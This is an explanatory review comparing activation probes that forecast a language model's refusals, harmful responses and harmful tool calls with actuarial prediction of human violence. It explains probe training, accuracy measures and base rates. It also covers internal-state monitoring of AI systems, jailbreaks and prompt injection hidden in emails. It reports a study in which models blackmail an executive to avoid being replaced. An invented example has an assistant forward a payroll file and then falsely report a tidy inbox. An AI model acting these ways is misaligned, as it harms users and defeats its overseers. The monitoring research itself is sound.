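# Predicting a Language Model's Harmful Behavior from Its Internal State Before It Acts

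## What is predicted, from what, and when?

A large language model computes millions of numbers between receiving a prompt and producing its first word. Researchers train small classifiers on those numbers to predict whether the model will decline the request, answer it, write something harmful, or take a harmful action with the software it controls. These predictions resemble the actuarial prediction of human violence, which replaces case-by-case judgment with a fixed statistical rule based on the outcomes of past cases.

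Predicting harmful behavior from a model's internal state can cost less than screening every exchange with a second language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second model as capable as the first may double the bill. Their classifiers, which Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models, reuse numbers that the model computes anyway. Prediction also makes it possible to act before the harmful text exists, whereas a filter that reads finished responses can act only afterward.

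### From prompt to activations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight Meta model used throughout this literature, each list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. In each layer, an attention step brings information into each token's vector from the tokens before it, and then simple units called neurons process each vector separately. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, to a running total called the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

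Activations are the numbers a model computes in this way at each layer and each token. Most of the work discussed here reads the running total after a chosen layer. Activations are opaque to a human reader, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "lists of raw numbers". None of the numbers has a label such as "danger", so reading them takes a trained classifier.

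After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The model therefore processes the whole prompt before it produces the first token of a response. The prompt state is the set of activations at the last token of the prompt. As the model reasons and writes, each new token adds more activations, and the whole sequence of states is the trajectory.

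The last token is useful because attention only runs backward, so its vector can draw on the whole request, while the vector at the third word holds nothing about the tenth. In a chat system, this token is usually a formatting mark that opens the model's turn rather than part of the user's text. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to reason aloud about multiple-choice questions and trained classifiers to predict its final answer. On one question set, classifiers that read tokens from the first quarter of the question did about as well as chance. Accuracy rose slowly with later tokens and jumped near the end of the question.

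The model only has to produce the next token from the prompt state, so the state isn't guaranteed to hold information about the fiftieth word of a response. Whether it does is an empirical question. Ashok and May found that their forecasts were somewhat less accurate for longer outputs.

### How to train a probe

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads one property from activations. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, follow a recipe that is close to standard. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts. She runs the model over each one and saves the vector at the last token, at one fixed layer. She then lets the model write its response, and a judge model, meaning a language model that labels finished responses, marks the response harmful or harmless. Each prompt now supplies one row of data: 4,096 numbers and a label. Logistic regression looks for a list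 of weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

as close as possible to the labels, where *h* is the saved vector and *p* the forecast probability of harm. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds everything up and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A threshold turns the result into a flag.

A probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit 1,000 labeled examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. The fitting procedure therefore penalizes large weights, and researchers can tell whether the probe works only by testing it on prompts that weren't used to fit it. Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough for good forecasts.

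The researcher also has to choose which layer to probe. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, fits a probe at every layer and keeps the one that does best on a separate validation set. Counting from zero, this was layer 18 of 32 for one model, 21 of 34 for another and 26 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B. Ashok and May found that early layers always did poorly, and that whether middle or late layers worked better depended on the task. There is no reliable rule for choosing a layer, so researchers have to search, and searching on the test prompts would inflate the result.

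Keeping test prompts truly unseen is hard. In an earlier round of work, Li and colleagues split the data by row, so the same underlying request could appear in both training and testing. Item numbers in the prompts also correlated with the labels. A probe could have scored well by recognizing a familiar request or an item number. They then fixed the numbering, kept all copies of a request on one side of the split and trained new probes. A test on unseen prompts measures predictive validity, which is how well a score agrees with an outcome observed later, in cases not used to build the score.

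The labels deserve as much suspicion as the split. Harmfulness is a matter of judgment, unlike properties a program can easily check, such as whether a response has three bullet points. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two judge models sorted the same responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance, and agreed on 89.1% of them. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used three judges and kept only the responses on which all three agreed. This gives cleaner labels but removes the borderline responses, which are presumably the hardest to forecast.

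### Four things a probe can predict

Studies in this area forecast at least four different outcomes.

The first target is a harmful request. Whether a request is harmful depends only on the prompt, so a researcher can label it without running the model. Kramár and colleagues train request probes to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The second target is refusal, and a refusal probe predicts whether the model will decline. The third is a harmful response, the target Wang and colleagues chose, and a response probe predicts whether the finished response will be harmful. The last target is a harmful action, which for a model with tools is usually a tool call, such as a command to send an email, delete a file or move money.

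A few invented cases show that a request, the model's response and its actions can differ in whether they are harmful. If a user asks how to build a pipe bomb and the model declines, the request is harmful but the response is not. If another user asks for ransomware and the model gives a page of generic advice about encryption, the request is harmful and the model hasn't refused, but nobody could use the answer in an attack. If a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a toddler and the model states an adult dose, the request is innocent but the response is dangerous. Finally, suppose a user asks an assistant with access to a mailbox to tidy it up, and the assistant forwards the payroll file to a stranger, then reports that the inbox is in order. The text of the report is harmless, but forwarding the file is harmful.

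Li and colleagues report an example of the first case. A user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model replied that it could not fulfill the request. From the same prompt, their request probe correctly gave the request a high score (0.998), and their response probe correctly gave the response a low one (0.069).

*SafeSwitch* (2025) splits the response forecast into two stages, which predict whether the request is unsafe and whether the model will comply. This works for the pipe bomb example but misses the toddler example, because the first stage classifies an innocent request as safe no matter how harmful the answer is.

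Refusal and harm aren't opposites either. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, study situations in which a model can preserve a goal only by doing harm, for instance by blackmailing an executive who plans to replace it. They label each run as harm, refusal or neither, and split the rate of harm into two factors:

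rate of harmful action = share of runs that reach harm or refusal × share of those runs that end in harm

If 40% of runs end in either harm or refusal, and half of those are harmful, the overall rate of harm is 20%. In the simulated office environments, low rates of harm came mostly from runs that ended in neither. Even a perfect refusal probe would have been little help in predicting harm there, because most runs without a refusal were also harmless.

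An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that a tool-using model reads while working for an innocent user. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) separates exposure, where the malicious text is present in what the model has read, from commitment, where the model goes on to make the unsafe call. A probe can detect exposure and still be of little use for predicting commitment. This is the same distinction as between request and response, except that the harmful request doesn't come from the user.

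### Four times to read

A probe can predict the same target early or late. Ashok and May, *PRISM*, and Li and colleagues (for their main response probe) make the prediction at the end of the prompt, when only the prompt state is available.

Wang and colleagues' probe reads the model's internal state just after the first token of the response and predicts how harmful the complete response will be. By then, the state reflects the choice of first token, which was still open at the end of the prompt. That choice matters because a response that begins "Sure" tends to continue differently from one that begins "I'm sorry".

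Many current models write long reasoning before they answer, which gives a third opportunity for prediction. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) tracks probe scores throughout that reasoning, producing a curve instead of a single number.

The fourth point at which the model's internal state can be read is just before a tool call. By then, the model may have read files, web pages and the results of earlier calls that were not in its context when the user sent the prompt. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) applies two probes to the state at this point. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the coming action carries low, medium or high risk. Sinha measures how early a warning comes by its lead time, the number of steps between the first flag and the unsafe call. A lead time of zero means that the first flag came at the unsafe step.

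The later a probe reads the model's internal state, the more likely it is to be detecting harm that has already happened instead of predicting it. The labels used to train the probe can obscure which it is doing. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sorts published probes by the unit of text that is labeled. Google's probes for Gemini learn from labels on whole traces, and OpenAI's learn from labels on single turns of a conversation. Only one of the six published probes in the comparison learns from labels on individual tokens. A label on a whole turn records only that harm occurs somewhere in it, so when a probe trained on such labels fires halfway through the turn, the harmful sentence may already be written or may still be to come.

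Timing also determines how a warning can be used. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software system for running probes on live models, offers one kind of probe that can abort a response midway and another that only observes. The second kind can help an investigator afterward, but it can't stop the model from sending an email.

### Measures of accuracy

Suppose a probe forecasts the harmfulness of 1,000 responses, and a judge model then labels them.

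| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that turn out harmful, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful cases that the probe flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 80 of 800, or 10%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that turn out harmful, here 160 of 240, or 67%. This last figure is the one that matters to whoever acts on a flag, and it depends on the base rate as well as the probe.

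Accuracy is the share of all forecasts that are right, here 880 of 1,000, or 88%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a probe that never flagged anything would be right 80% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on harmful cases (80%) and harmless ones (90%), which gives 85% for this probe and 50% for one that never flags anything.

F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it stays low if either of them is low. In the table it is 73%. Some studies also compute F1 with harmless cases as the thing to find (92% here) and report the average of the two, 82.5%. Readers need to know when a study reports this average, called the macro F1, because it can approach 50% even when the probe finds no harm at all. In one of the tests by Wang and colleagues, a text classifier reached an accuracy of 98.94% and an F1 of 49.73%.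 These figures fit a test set of 94 responses, one of them harmful, in which the classifier flagged nothing. Their own method had the same accuracy and an F1 of 83.06%, which fits catching the one harmful response and raising one false alarm. The 33-point difference in F1 would then depend on a single response.

Unlike the measures so far, AUROC doesn't depend on where the threshold sits. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful response scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Of the 160,000 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless response, the table shows that 72% are in the right order, because only the harmful response was flagged, and 2% are in the wrong order, because only the harmless one was. The order of the remaining 26% depends on scores the table doesn't record, so the AUROC is between 0.72 and 0.98.

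Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all prompts to which a well-calibrated probe assigns a 30% chance of harm, about 30% end in harm. A probe can rank prompts perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, dividing all of a well-calibrated probe's probabilities by ten leaves its AUROC unchanged but makes every predicted risk far too low.

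Some probes can abstain. Ashok and May's probe gives a forecast only when its confidence passes a threshold. They set the threshold on separate data so that at least 90% of the forecasts on that data were right. Evaluating such a probe requires both its accuracy when it gives a forecast and its coverage, the share of cases in which it gives one.

### One prompt, several outcomes

Each completed response is either harmful or harmless, as in the table. But the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next, because the model draws its tokens at random from the probabilities it computes.

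Larsen measured how often a model's response to the same harmful prompt changes between runs. He gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and ran each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is). A judge labeled each response as refusal, partial answer or compliance, and the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. One request for harmful instructions led to 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full compliances. Some of the variation comes from the judge, since labels changed for 5% to 12% of prompts even with the random choice of tokens switched off. Most changes occurred on a minority of borderline prompts, and requests for copyrighted text changed label far more often than other requests.

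This limits how accurate a probe that reads the prompt state can be. Apart from hardware rounding errors, the state was the same in all 20 runs of that request, so the probe would have given the same score each time. The best yes-or-no forecast of full compliance, "no", is wrong in 8 of the 20 runs. A forecast of 40% would match the observed rate, but a researcher who runs each prompt once can't see that. For Llama-3.1-8B at the highest temperature, Larsen found that a single run matched the verdict from repeated runs only 90.3% of the time. *PRISM* draws 32 responses per scenario and language when it chooses a layer, which is enough to estimate a rate for each prompt.

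## How well can violence by people be predicted?

Researchers have tested forecasts of human violence for much longer than forecasts about language models. The best-tested instruments rank people better than chance, with an AUROC (usually written AUC in psychiatric papers) of about 0.70. They are better at identifying people who won't be violent than people who will.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

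In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of combining the facts of a case. In clinical prediction an expert weighs the facts mentally, while statistical (or actuarial) prediction uses a fixed rule.

An equation can rely on information as subjective as the information clinicians use. In one early comparison, an equation predicted how patients would respond to shock therapy much better than the psychiatric staff did, even though its inputs were vague impressions of the kind the staff formed every day. Staff also judged the outcomes at a meeting, which probably made the staff's forecasts look more accurate than they were.

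Meehl had about 20 such comparisons and concluded that they strongly favored statistics. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his contribution, he also convincingly answered the psychologists who thought the contrast between clinical and statistical prediction was artificial.

William Grove and colleagues (2000) later collected 136 studies from many fields of prediction. They counted nearly half of the studies as ties, and the statistical rule was more accurate in most of the rest. The clinician was more accurate in no more than 5% of the studies, according to a 1996 preface in which Meehl summarized the result before its publication, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

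Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's result applies only when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and the forecaster's score is an average over many cases. To see why a rule does well under these conditions, suppose that of every 100 patients with a certain record, 30 become violent. A rule that predicts "not violent" for all of them makes 30 errors. A clinician who predicts violence for 20 of the 100 makes fewer errors only if more than 10 of those 20 become violent, which requires her to know something that isn't in the record.

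Probes meet all three of Recht's conditions. The outcome is usually classed as either harmful or harmless, activations are already numbers, and researchers score probes over whole test sets.

Unaided clinicians can predict violence to some extent. *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (Skeem and Monahan, 2011) describes the last major study of their predictions, from 1993. The clinicians picked out a group that was more violent than the comparison group, and its violence was more serious. But they also missed many violent patients and raised many false alarms.

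### How to build an instrument

Skeem and Monahan divide risk assessment into four steps: choosing the risk factors, scoring each one, combining the scores, and producing a final estimate. An unaided clinician has no rules for any of these steps.

The HCR-20 is a widely used checklist of 20 items. The assessor marks each item 0 if absent, 1 if possibly present and 2 if definitely present, then makes an overall judgment. The manual doesn't require adding up the marks, because a single item can be enough to make someone dangerous. Psychologists call this approach structured professional judgment.

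The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG, has 12 items and sets rules for all four steps. Its developers want the score to replace the clinician's judgment altogether.

In *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026), Sivak, Forsman and colleagues updated FoVOx, a Swedish actuarial tool that estimates the risk of violence by patients who leave forensic psychiatric care, which is compulsory treatment that a court imposes after an offense. They used national registers to find the age, sex, diagnoses, medication and criminal history of 906 patients who left this care between 2008 and 2023. The outcome was a conviction for a violent crime committed within 12 or 24 months of discharge. They then fitted a weight to each candidate factor and dropped the factors that added little to the prediction.

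The finished instrument is a weighted sum that a formula turns into a probability, much like a probe. Yukhnenko, Blackwood and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences*, give the formula for OxMore, a related tool for people on probation and similar sentences:

p = 1 − e^(−H · e^S)

Here *S* is the sum of the weights of a person's risk factors, and *H* is the baseline hazard, the risk that builds up over the follow-up period for someone with none of them. Each factor therefore multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount. In the updated FoVOx, a history of violent crime multiplies it by 3.9, and treatment with the antipsychotic drug clozapine multiplies it by 0.3. If *H* were 0.03, a patient with neither factor would have a 3.0% risk. With a history of violent crime, the risk would be 11.0%, and with both factors it would be 3.4%.

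Many instruments sort people into bands such as low, moderate and high risk. Sivak and colleagues prefer to report risk as a percentage, because bands hide differences between the people in them and professionals disagree about what "high" means.

A prediction tool can easily be fitted to accidents of the sample instead of real patterns. To guard against this, Sivak and colleagues kept to roughly 10 cases of reoffending per candidate factor. A probe with 4,096 weights would need about 41,000 harmful responses to meet the same rule. Probe builders work with far fewer, so they need tests on unseen cases even more.

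The original FoVOx had an AUROC of 0.77 on the patients its developers used to build it. Sivak and colleagues applied the unchanged formula to 767 patients who left care between 2014 and 2023, of whom 118 received a new conviction for violence. The AUROC fell to 0.69 at 12 months and 0.71 at 24 months. Part of the drop may be due to differences between the two groups, since the first had also included people who received psychiatric treatment in prison.

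The updated version again reached 0.77, but only on the patients whose data were used to fit its weights. To estimate how much this inflated the score, Sivak and colleagues refitted the model on 500 random resamples of the same patients. The correction lowered its c-index, a measure similar to the AUROC that allows for unequal follow-up times, from 0.75 to 0.72. The original tool's c-index in the newer patients was 0.69. The update therefore looks like a small improvement, but it still needs to be tested on patients whose data were not used to build it.

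### Results across many instruments

*Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) is the most widely cited review of these instruments. It covers 73 samples from 13 countries in which researchers had applied one of nine common instruments to new people. The samples included 24,847 people, of whom 23.7% offended again over an average of about four years. Many published papers lacked the necessary counts of hits and misses, so Fazel and colleagues obtained the counts for 43 of the samples directly from the researchers.

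Thirty samples tested instruments for violent offending. Fazel and colleagues treated a rating of moderate or high risk as a flag and found:

| Measure | Result for violent offending |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% |
| False-alarm rate | 64% |
| Positive predictive value (median) | 41% |
| Negative predictive value (median) | 91% |
| AUROC (median) | 0.72 |

Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who don't go on to offend. In the median sample, 32% of people offended violently. Being flagged raised a person's estimated risk only to 41%, while not being flagged lowered it to 9%. Fazel and colleagues suggest using the instruments to screen out low-risk people, but reject using them as the sole basis for detention, sentencing or release.

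This pattern depends partly on the choice of threshold. When Fazel and colleagues flagged only people rated high risk, false alarms fell considerably, but sensitivity also fell. The positive predictive value ranged from 27% to 60% across the middle half of the samples, partly because violence was much more common in some than in others.

Actuarial instruments did no better in this review than structured professional judgment, which qualifies Meehl's result. Once a tool fixes which facts to collect and how to score them, leaving the final judgment to a professional seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. However, the review mostly compares results from different groups of people, so it could miss a modest difference.

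Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, reviewed a narrower literature of 50 studies, which tested 36 instruments on 10,460 patients after their release from secure hospitals. Their main estimates pooled only independent validations with at least 100 patients. The AUROC for violent reoffending was 0.69 for both the HCR-20 and the VRAG, and 0.64 for the Static-99, which was designed to predict sexual reoffending.

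AUROCs in individual studies ranged from 0.39, which is worse than guessing, to 0.86. Nineteen of the 50 studies had fewer than 100 patients, and small studies were especially likely to do no better than chance. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 as having a high risk of bias, although they warn that their checklist, made for general medicine, may be too strict for this field. Most studies reported only the AUROC, and just one checked calibration.

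OxMore did somewhat better than these instruments. Yukhnenko and colleagues built it with data from 43,192 people with community sentences in Sweden and tested it on 16,484 others from different regions, where its c-index for violence was 0.75. Those people varied more than patients in secure hospitals do, which probably made them easier to rank by risk.

### Why the results cluster near 0.70

An AUROC near 0.70 leaves a great deal of overlap between violent and nonviolent people. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width,

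AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where *d* is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A gap of 0.8 gives an AUROC of 0.714. About one violent person in five would then score below the average nonviolent person. The researchers behind *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* (2025) refer to a "glass ceiling" on AUROC values in this field.

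Skeem and Monahan report a meta-analysis of 28 studies in which nine instruments had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.71. The meta-analysis described the instruments as essentially "interchangeable". They probably perform similarly because they measure much the same thing.

In 2005, three psychologists, Kroner, Mills and Morgan, printed the items of four well-validated risk assessment instruments on strips of paper, shook the strips in a coffee can and drew items at random to make four new instruments. The new instruments predicted offending as well as the originals. Most of the items fell under four overlapping themes: criminal history, an irresponsible lifestyle, psychopathy and criminal attitudes, and problems with drugs or alcohol.

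*Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (Buchanan, 2008) reports that combining risk assessment instruments doesn't improve prediction much, as we would expect if the instruments share information. It also notes that past violence and basic social facts such as age and sex can predict most of the violent acts that more exhaustive methods can. An adult with a previous conviction for violence is 14 times more likely to commit a violent offense than one with a nonviolent conviction.

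Overlap explains why no instrument is clearly the best, but not why they all reach only about 0.70 instead of 0.90. Buchanan discusses several possible reasons. One is that researchers often test instruments on people who already have a criminal record or a history of violence. If every patient in a hospital has a criminal record, having one can't distinguish the dangerous patients from the rest. Another is that poor measurement of the outcome lowers accuracy.

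Better methods have brought only limited gains. The MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study followed 1,136 discharged patients, examined 134 variables, and identified violence through repeated interviews and reports from other informants. A later test of the resulting method gave AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.70, depending on the measure of violence.

Prevention may also make forecasts look worse than they are. If staff closely treat and supervise a high-risk patient and no violence follows, researchers record a false alarm whether the forecast was wrong or the treatment worked. Ogonah and colleagues expect this to lower measured accuracy. Fazel and colleagues tested for such an effect and found no difference between studies that followed patients forward in time, where staff were more likely to act on a high score, and studies that worked backward from old files.

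Chance may also limit how well violence can be predicted. Most forecasting models rest on the assumption that certain people in a group will become violent and that the difficulty is finding them. Buchanan raises the possibility that a different set of patients would become violent if the same events could be run again. If so, even complete knowledge of each patient at discharge would not prevent all prediction errors.

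Nobody can run Larsen's language model experiment on people, so violence researchers have to guess how much of their prediction error is due to chance.

An AUROC near 0.70 isn't unusual in medicine. Fazel and colleagues cite values from 0.57 to 0.86 for the Framingham score, a standard predictor of heart disease. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a false positive for violence, unlike one for heart disease, can keep someone locked up.

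### The criterion problem

Researchers want to predict violence, but the outcome they check their forecasts against, which psychologists call the criterion, is usually an official record of it. Of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed, 47 relied on recorded offenses, most often new convictions. Only three asked patients or people who knew them about violent behavior.

Many assaults never reach a court, so an instrument that predicts violence perfectly can still look inaccurate when researchers judge it by convictions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients commit violence, an instrument flags exactly those 100, and courts convict 50 of them. Half of the flags would then count as false alarms.

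Errors in measuring the outcome can also make an instrument look more accurate than it is. If police watch people with a record more closely, past convictions will predict new ones partly because they predict who gets caught. Yukhnenko and colleagues accept that convictions undercount reoffending but argue that they probably capture the more serious offenses.

The results also depend on how researchers define violence. Buchanan cites the Epidemiologic Catchment Area study, in which 17% of the sample reported some violence in the previous 12 months. In a trial of antipsychotic drugs, 3.6% of patients attacked someone with a weapon or caused serious injury within six months. The studies covered different people and periods, but much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as violence. Sivak and colleagues count homicide, robbery, unlawful threats and harassment as violent crime,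 and their yes-or-no outcome gives each the same weight.

Judge models create the same problem for probes, because a judge's label is only a record of harm. Random mistakes by the judge make a good probe look worse. Consistent mistakes are harder to notice, because a probe trained and tested on the same judge's labels can score higher by reproducing the judge's mistakes.

### Static and dynamic risk factors

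A static risk factor is a fixed or nearly fixed fact about a person's history, while a dynamic risk factor is a current state that could change. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* (2025), a plan for a review of AI in psychiatric risk assessment, gives young age at first offense as an example of a static factor. Its examples of dynamic factors include active psychiatric symptoms, current drug use, mood and whether the patient is following treatment.

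In the same sense, a user's request to a language model is static and the model's internal state is dynamic.

Psychologists disagree about how much dynamic factors add. Skeem and Monahan describe an exchange in which Christopher Baird argued that these factors dilute short formulas built on past behavior, and Don Andrews replied that broader instruments can predict equally well. The HCR-20 allows a rough test, because its first 10 items cover history and the rest cover the patient's current condition and future circumstances. In the review by Ogonah and colleagues, the 10 historical items alone had a pooled AUROC of 0.72, against 0.69 for all 20. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the historical items alone aren't demonstrably better, but there is no sign that the other 10 helped.

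OxMore provides a more direct comparison. Yukhnenko and colleagues followed 59,676 people who received community sentences between 2007 and 2013, of whom 7% committed a violent offense during follow-up. They built three models, the first using only what was known at sentencing. The second used the same facts but recalculated the risk every month to reflect how long the person had gone without offending. The full model also used new events, such as a psychiatric hospital stay, a brain injury, self-harm or being violently attacked. It gave extra weight to events within the past week or month where this improved the forecast.

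| Model | c-index, violent offending | c-index, any offending |
|---|---|---|
| Facts at sentencing only | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Plus time without offending | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Plus new events and changed circumstances | 0.75 | 0.72 |

These results are for people in regions that were not used to build the models. Current information improved the ranking by 0.02 to 0.03 and made a larger difference to the predicted probabilities. The model that used only the facts at sentencing increasingly overestimated everyone's risk, because people who go months without offending become less likely to offend. Accounting for the time without an offense corrected most of the error.

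The test may understate how well dynamic factors can predict reoffending. Swedish registers update employment and income only once a year, and they contain nothing about mood, impulsiveness or who a person spends time with. Yukhnenko and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which updated assessments predicted imminent reoffending better than the first assessment did.

Shortening the forecast period doesn't seem to improve accuracy by itself, though many clinicians believe it does. Buchanan reports that reviews find no advantage for short-term forecasts once they allow for how common violence is over each period. Ogonah and colleagues also found no difference between follow-up periods.

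Dynamic factors can also show what to change. As Skeem and Monahan put it, a parole board can advise a prisoner to learn a trade but not to undo a past assault. Changing a factor reduces violence only if the factor causes violence as well as predicting it. For example, the hazard was low for patients on clozapine, but Sivak and colleagues didn't test whether the drug prevented violence or doctors gave it to patients who were already less likely to offend.

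## How well can a refusal be predicted?

Refusals are much easier to predict than human violence. The best refusal probes described here have an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for the best-tested violence risk instruments. But refusals can largely be predicted from the wording of the request alone, so not all of the probes' accuracy comes from reading the model's state.

### Forecasts with the option to abstain

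Ashok and May trained a probe to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would refuse a request. They took malicious and harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes blunt harmful requests and elaborate attempts to trick a model into helping. The probe read the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, at layer 18 of 32. When the probe abstained, the model responded as usual.

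The abstention rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use held-out cases to limit how often a classifier's forecasts are wrong. The probe's confidence is the probability it gives to the likelier outcome, so a 12% chance of refusal is a forecast of compliance with 88% confidence. On their validation set, Ashok and May looked for the lowest threshold *q* at which

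(correct forecasts with confidence ≥ q) / (all forecasts with confidence ≥ q) ≥ 0.9

Suppose the validation set has 200 prompts and the probe is right on 164 of them, or 82%. Keeping only forecasts with a confidence of at least 0.7 leaves 150, of which 129 are right, or 86%, which is below the 90% target. At a threshold of 0.8, 120 remain and 109 are right, or 91%. If no threshold in between meets the target, the probe then gives a forecast only when its confidence is at least 0.8. If no threshold meets it, the probe always abstains. The probe can be expected to meet the target on new prompts only if they resemble the validation set.

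With this rule, more than 90% of the probe's forecasts of refusal or compliance were right on each of three sets of prompts, but the share of prompts with a forecast varied widely:

| Prompts | The model should refuse if | Share with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | the request is malicious | 83% |
| SelfAware | the question has no answer | 44% |
| KnownUnknown | the question has no answer | 15% |

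The probe gave a forecast for about 83 of every 100 WildJailbreak prompts and was wrong on at most 8 of those 83. The same method did much worse on other targets. When Ashok and May tried to predict whether the model would express low confidence in its answer, the probes typically gave a forecast for only about 4% of prompts. Probes for predicting wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were about as accurate as guessing.

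The WildJailbreak result is weaker evidence of the model's own inclinations than it seems, because Ashok and May instructed the model to refuse malicious requests and comply with the rest. If the model follows that instruction, it refuses nearly the same requests that are labeled malicious, so a probe that only detects malicious requests would predict refusals about as well. In the other two datasets, the model reasoned aloud about each question before answering or declining, and that reasoning may have changed some outcomes after the probe made its prediction.

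In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Ashok and May report that a warning system built on their probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, so the probes had to find harmful requests that the model would not refuse. That task is closer to what a safety team needs, but the 91% figure is hard to interpret by itself. A fall from 50% to 4.5% and a fall from 2% to 0.18% are both reductions of 91%, and a system that blocked every prompt would achieve 100%. The abstract gives neither the starting rate nor the number of harmless prompts that the system blocked.

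### Refusals caught at a fixed false-alarm rate

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured how many refusals a probe catches when false alarms must stay rare. The task, which Gao calls LASR, is to predict before the first token of the response whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse. The data come from *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025), which examined probes trained on text that the monitored model hadn't written.

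Gao compared three forecasts, one based on the prompt's text, one on layer 12 activations averaged over the prompt, and one on both. For each forecast, Gao set two thresholds, one meant to keep false alarms below 5% and the other below 10%.

| Forecast based on | AUROC | Refusals caught at the 5% limit (actual false alarms) | Refusals caught at the 10% limit (actual false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
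| Text | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| Activations | 0.934 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
| Both | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |

The combined forecast had an AUROC of 0.935 but missed 28% of refusals at the stricter threshold, which is roughly what that AUROC implies. If the scores of refused and answered requests follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.935 means their averages are 2.1 standard deviations apart, and a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 69% of refusals. Gao's thresholds were also cautious, since they had to meet the false-alarm limit with 95% confidence. A less cautious 5% threshold on the activations caught 75%.

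The reported rates imply that the model refused about half of the test requests. At that base rate, about 97% of the combined forecast's flags at the stricter threshold were right. If the model had refused only 32% of requests, the median rate of violent offending in the studies Fazel and colleagues reviewed, about 93% of the flags would still have been right, compared with 41% for the violence instruments.

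Of the 969 requests in the test set, 207 also appeared in the training set, which could have inflated the results. On the 762 new requests, the combined forecast had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 71% and 77% of refusals at the two thresholds, so the overlap made little difference.

### Forecasts from the text alone

Researchers were predicting refusals before they could probe the models involved. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, could see only the prompts they sent to ChatGPT and its responses. They labeled 1,706 responses by hand and trained a classifier to recognize refusals, which they used to label ChatGPT's responses to 10,000 Quora questions. They then trained a second classifier to predict those labels from the questions alone.

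The best classifier recognized a refusal in the response with 96% accuracy but predicted one from the question with only 76%. That is a small improvement over predicting "comply" for every question, which would have been right about 69% of the time. The test questions came from a sample of 400 sincere questions and 600 "insincere" ones, which people post to shock, offend or make a point. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones.

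Reuter and Schulze found that mentions of Donald Trump, plural names of groups such as "men" or "muslims", and insults such as "stupid" were among the strongest predictors that ChatGPT would refuse a prompt. It usually answered questions that began with "what are". But changing a single word could change the outcome. For example, ChatGPT told a joke about men but refused to tell one about women.

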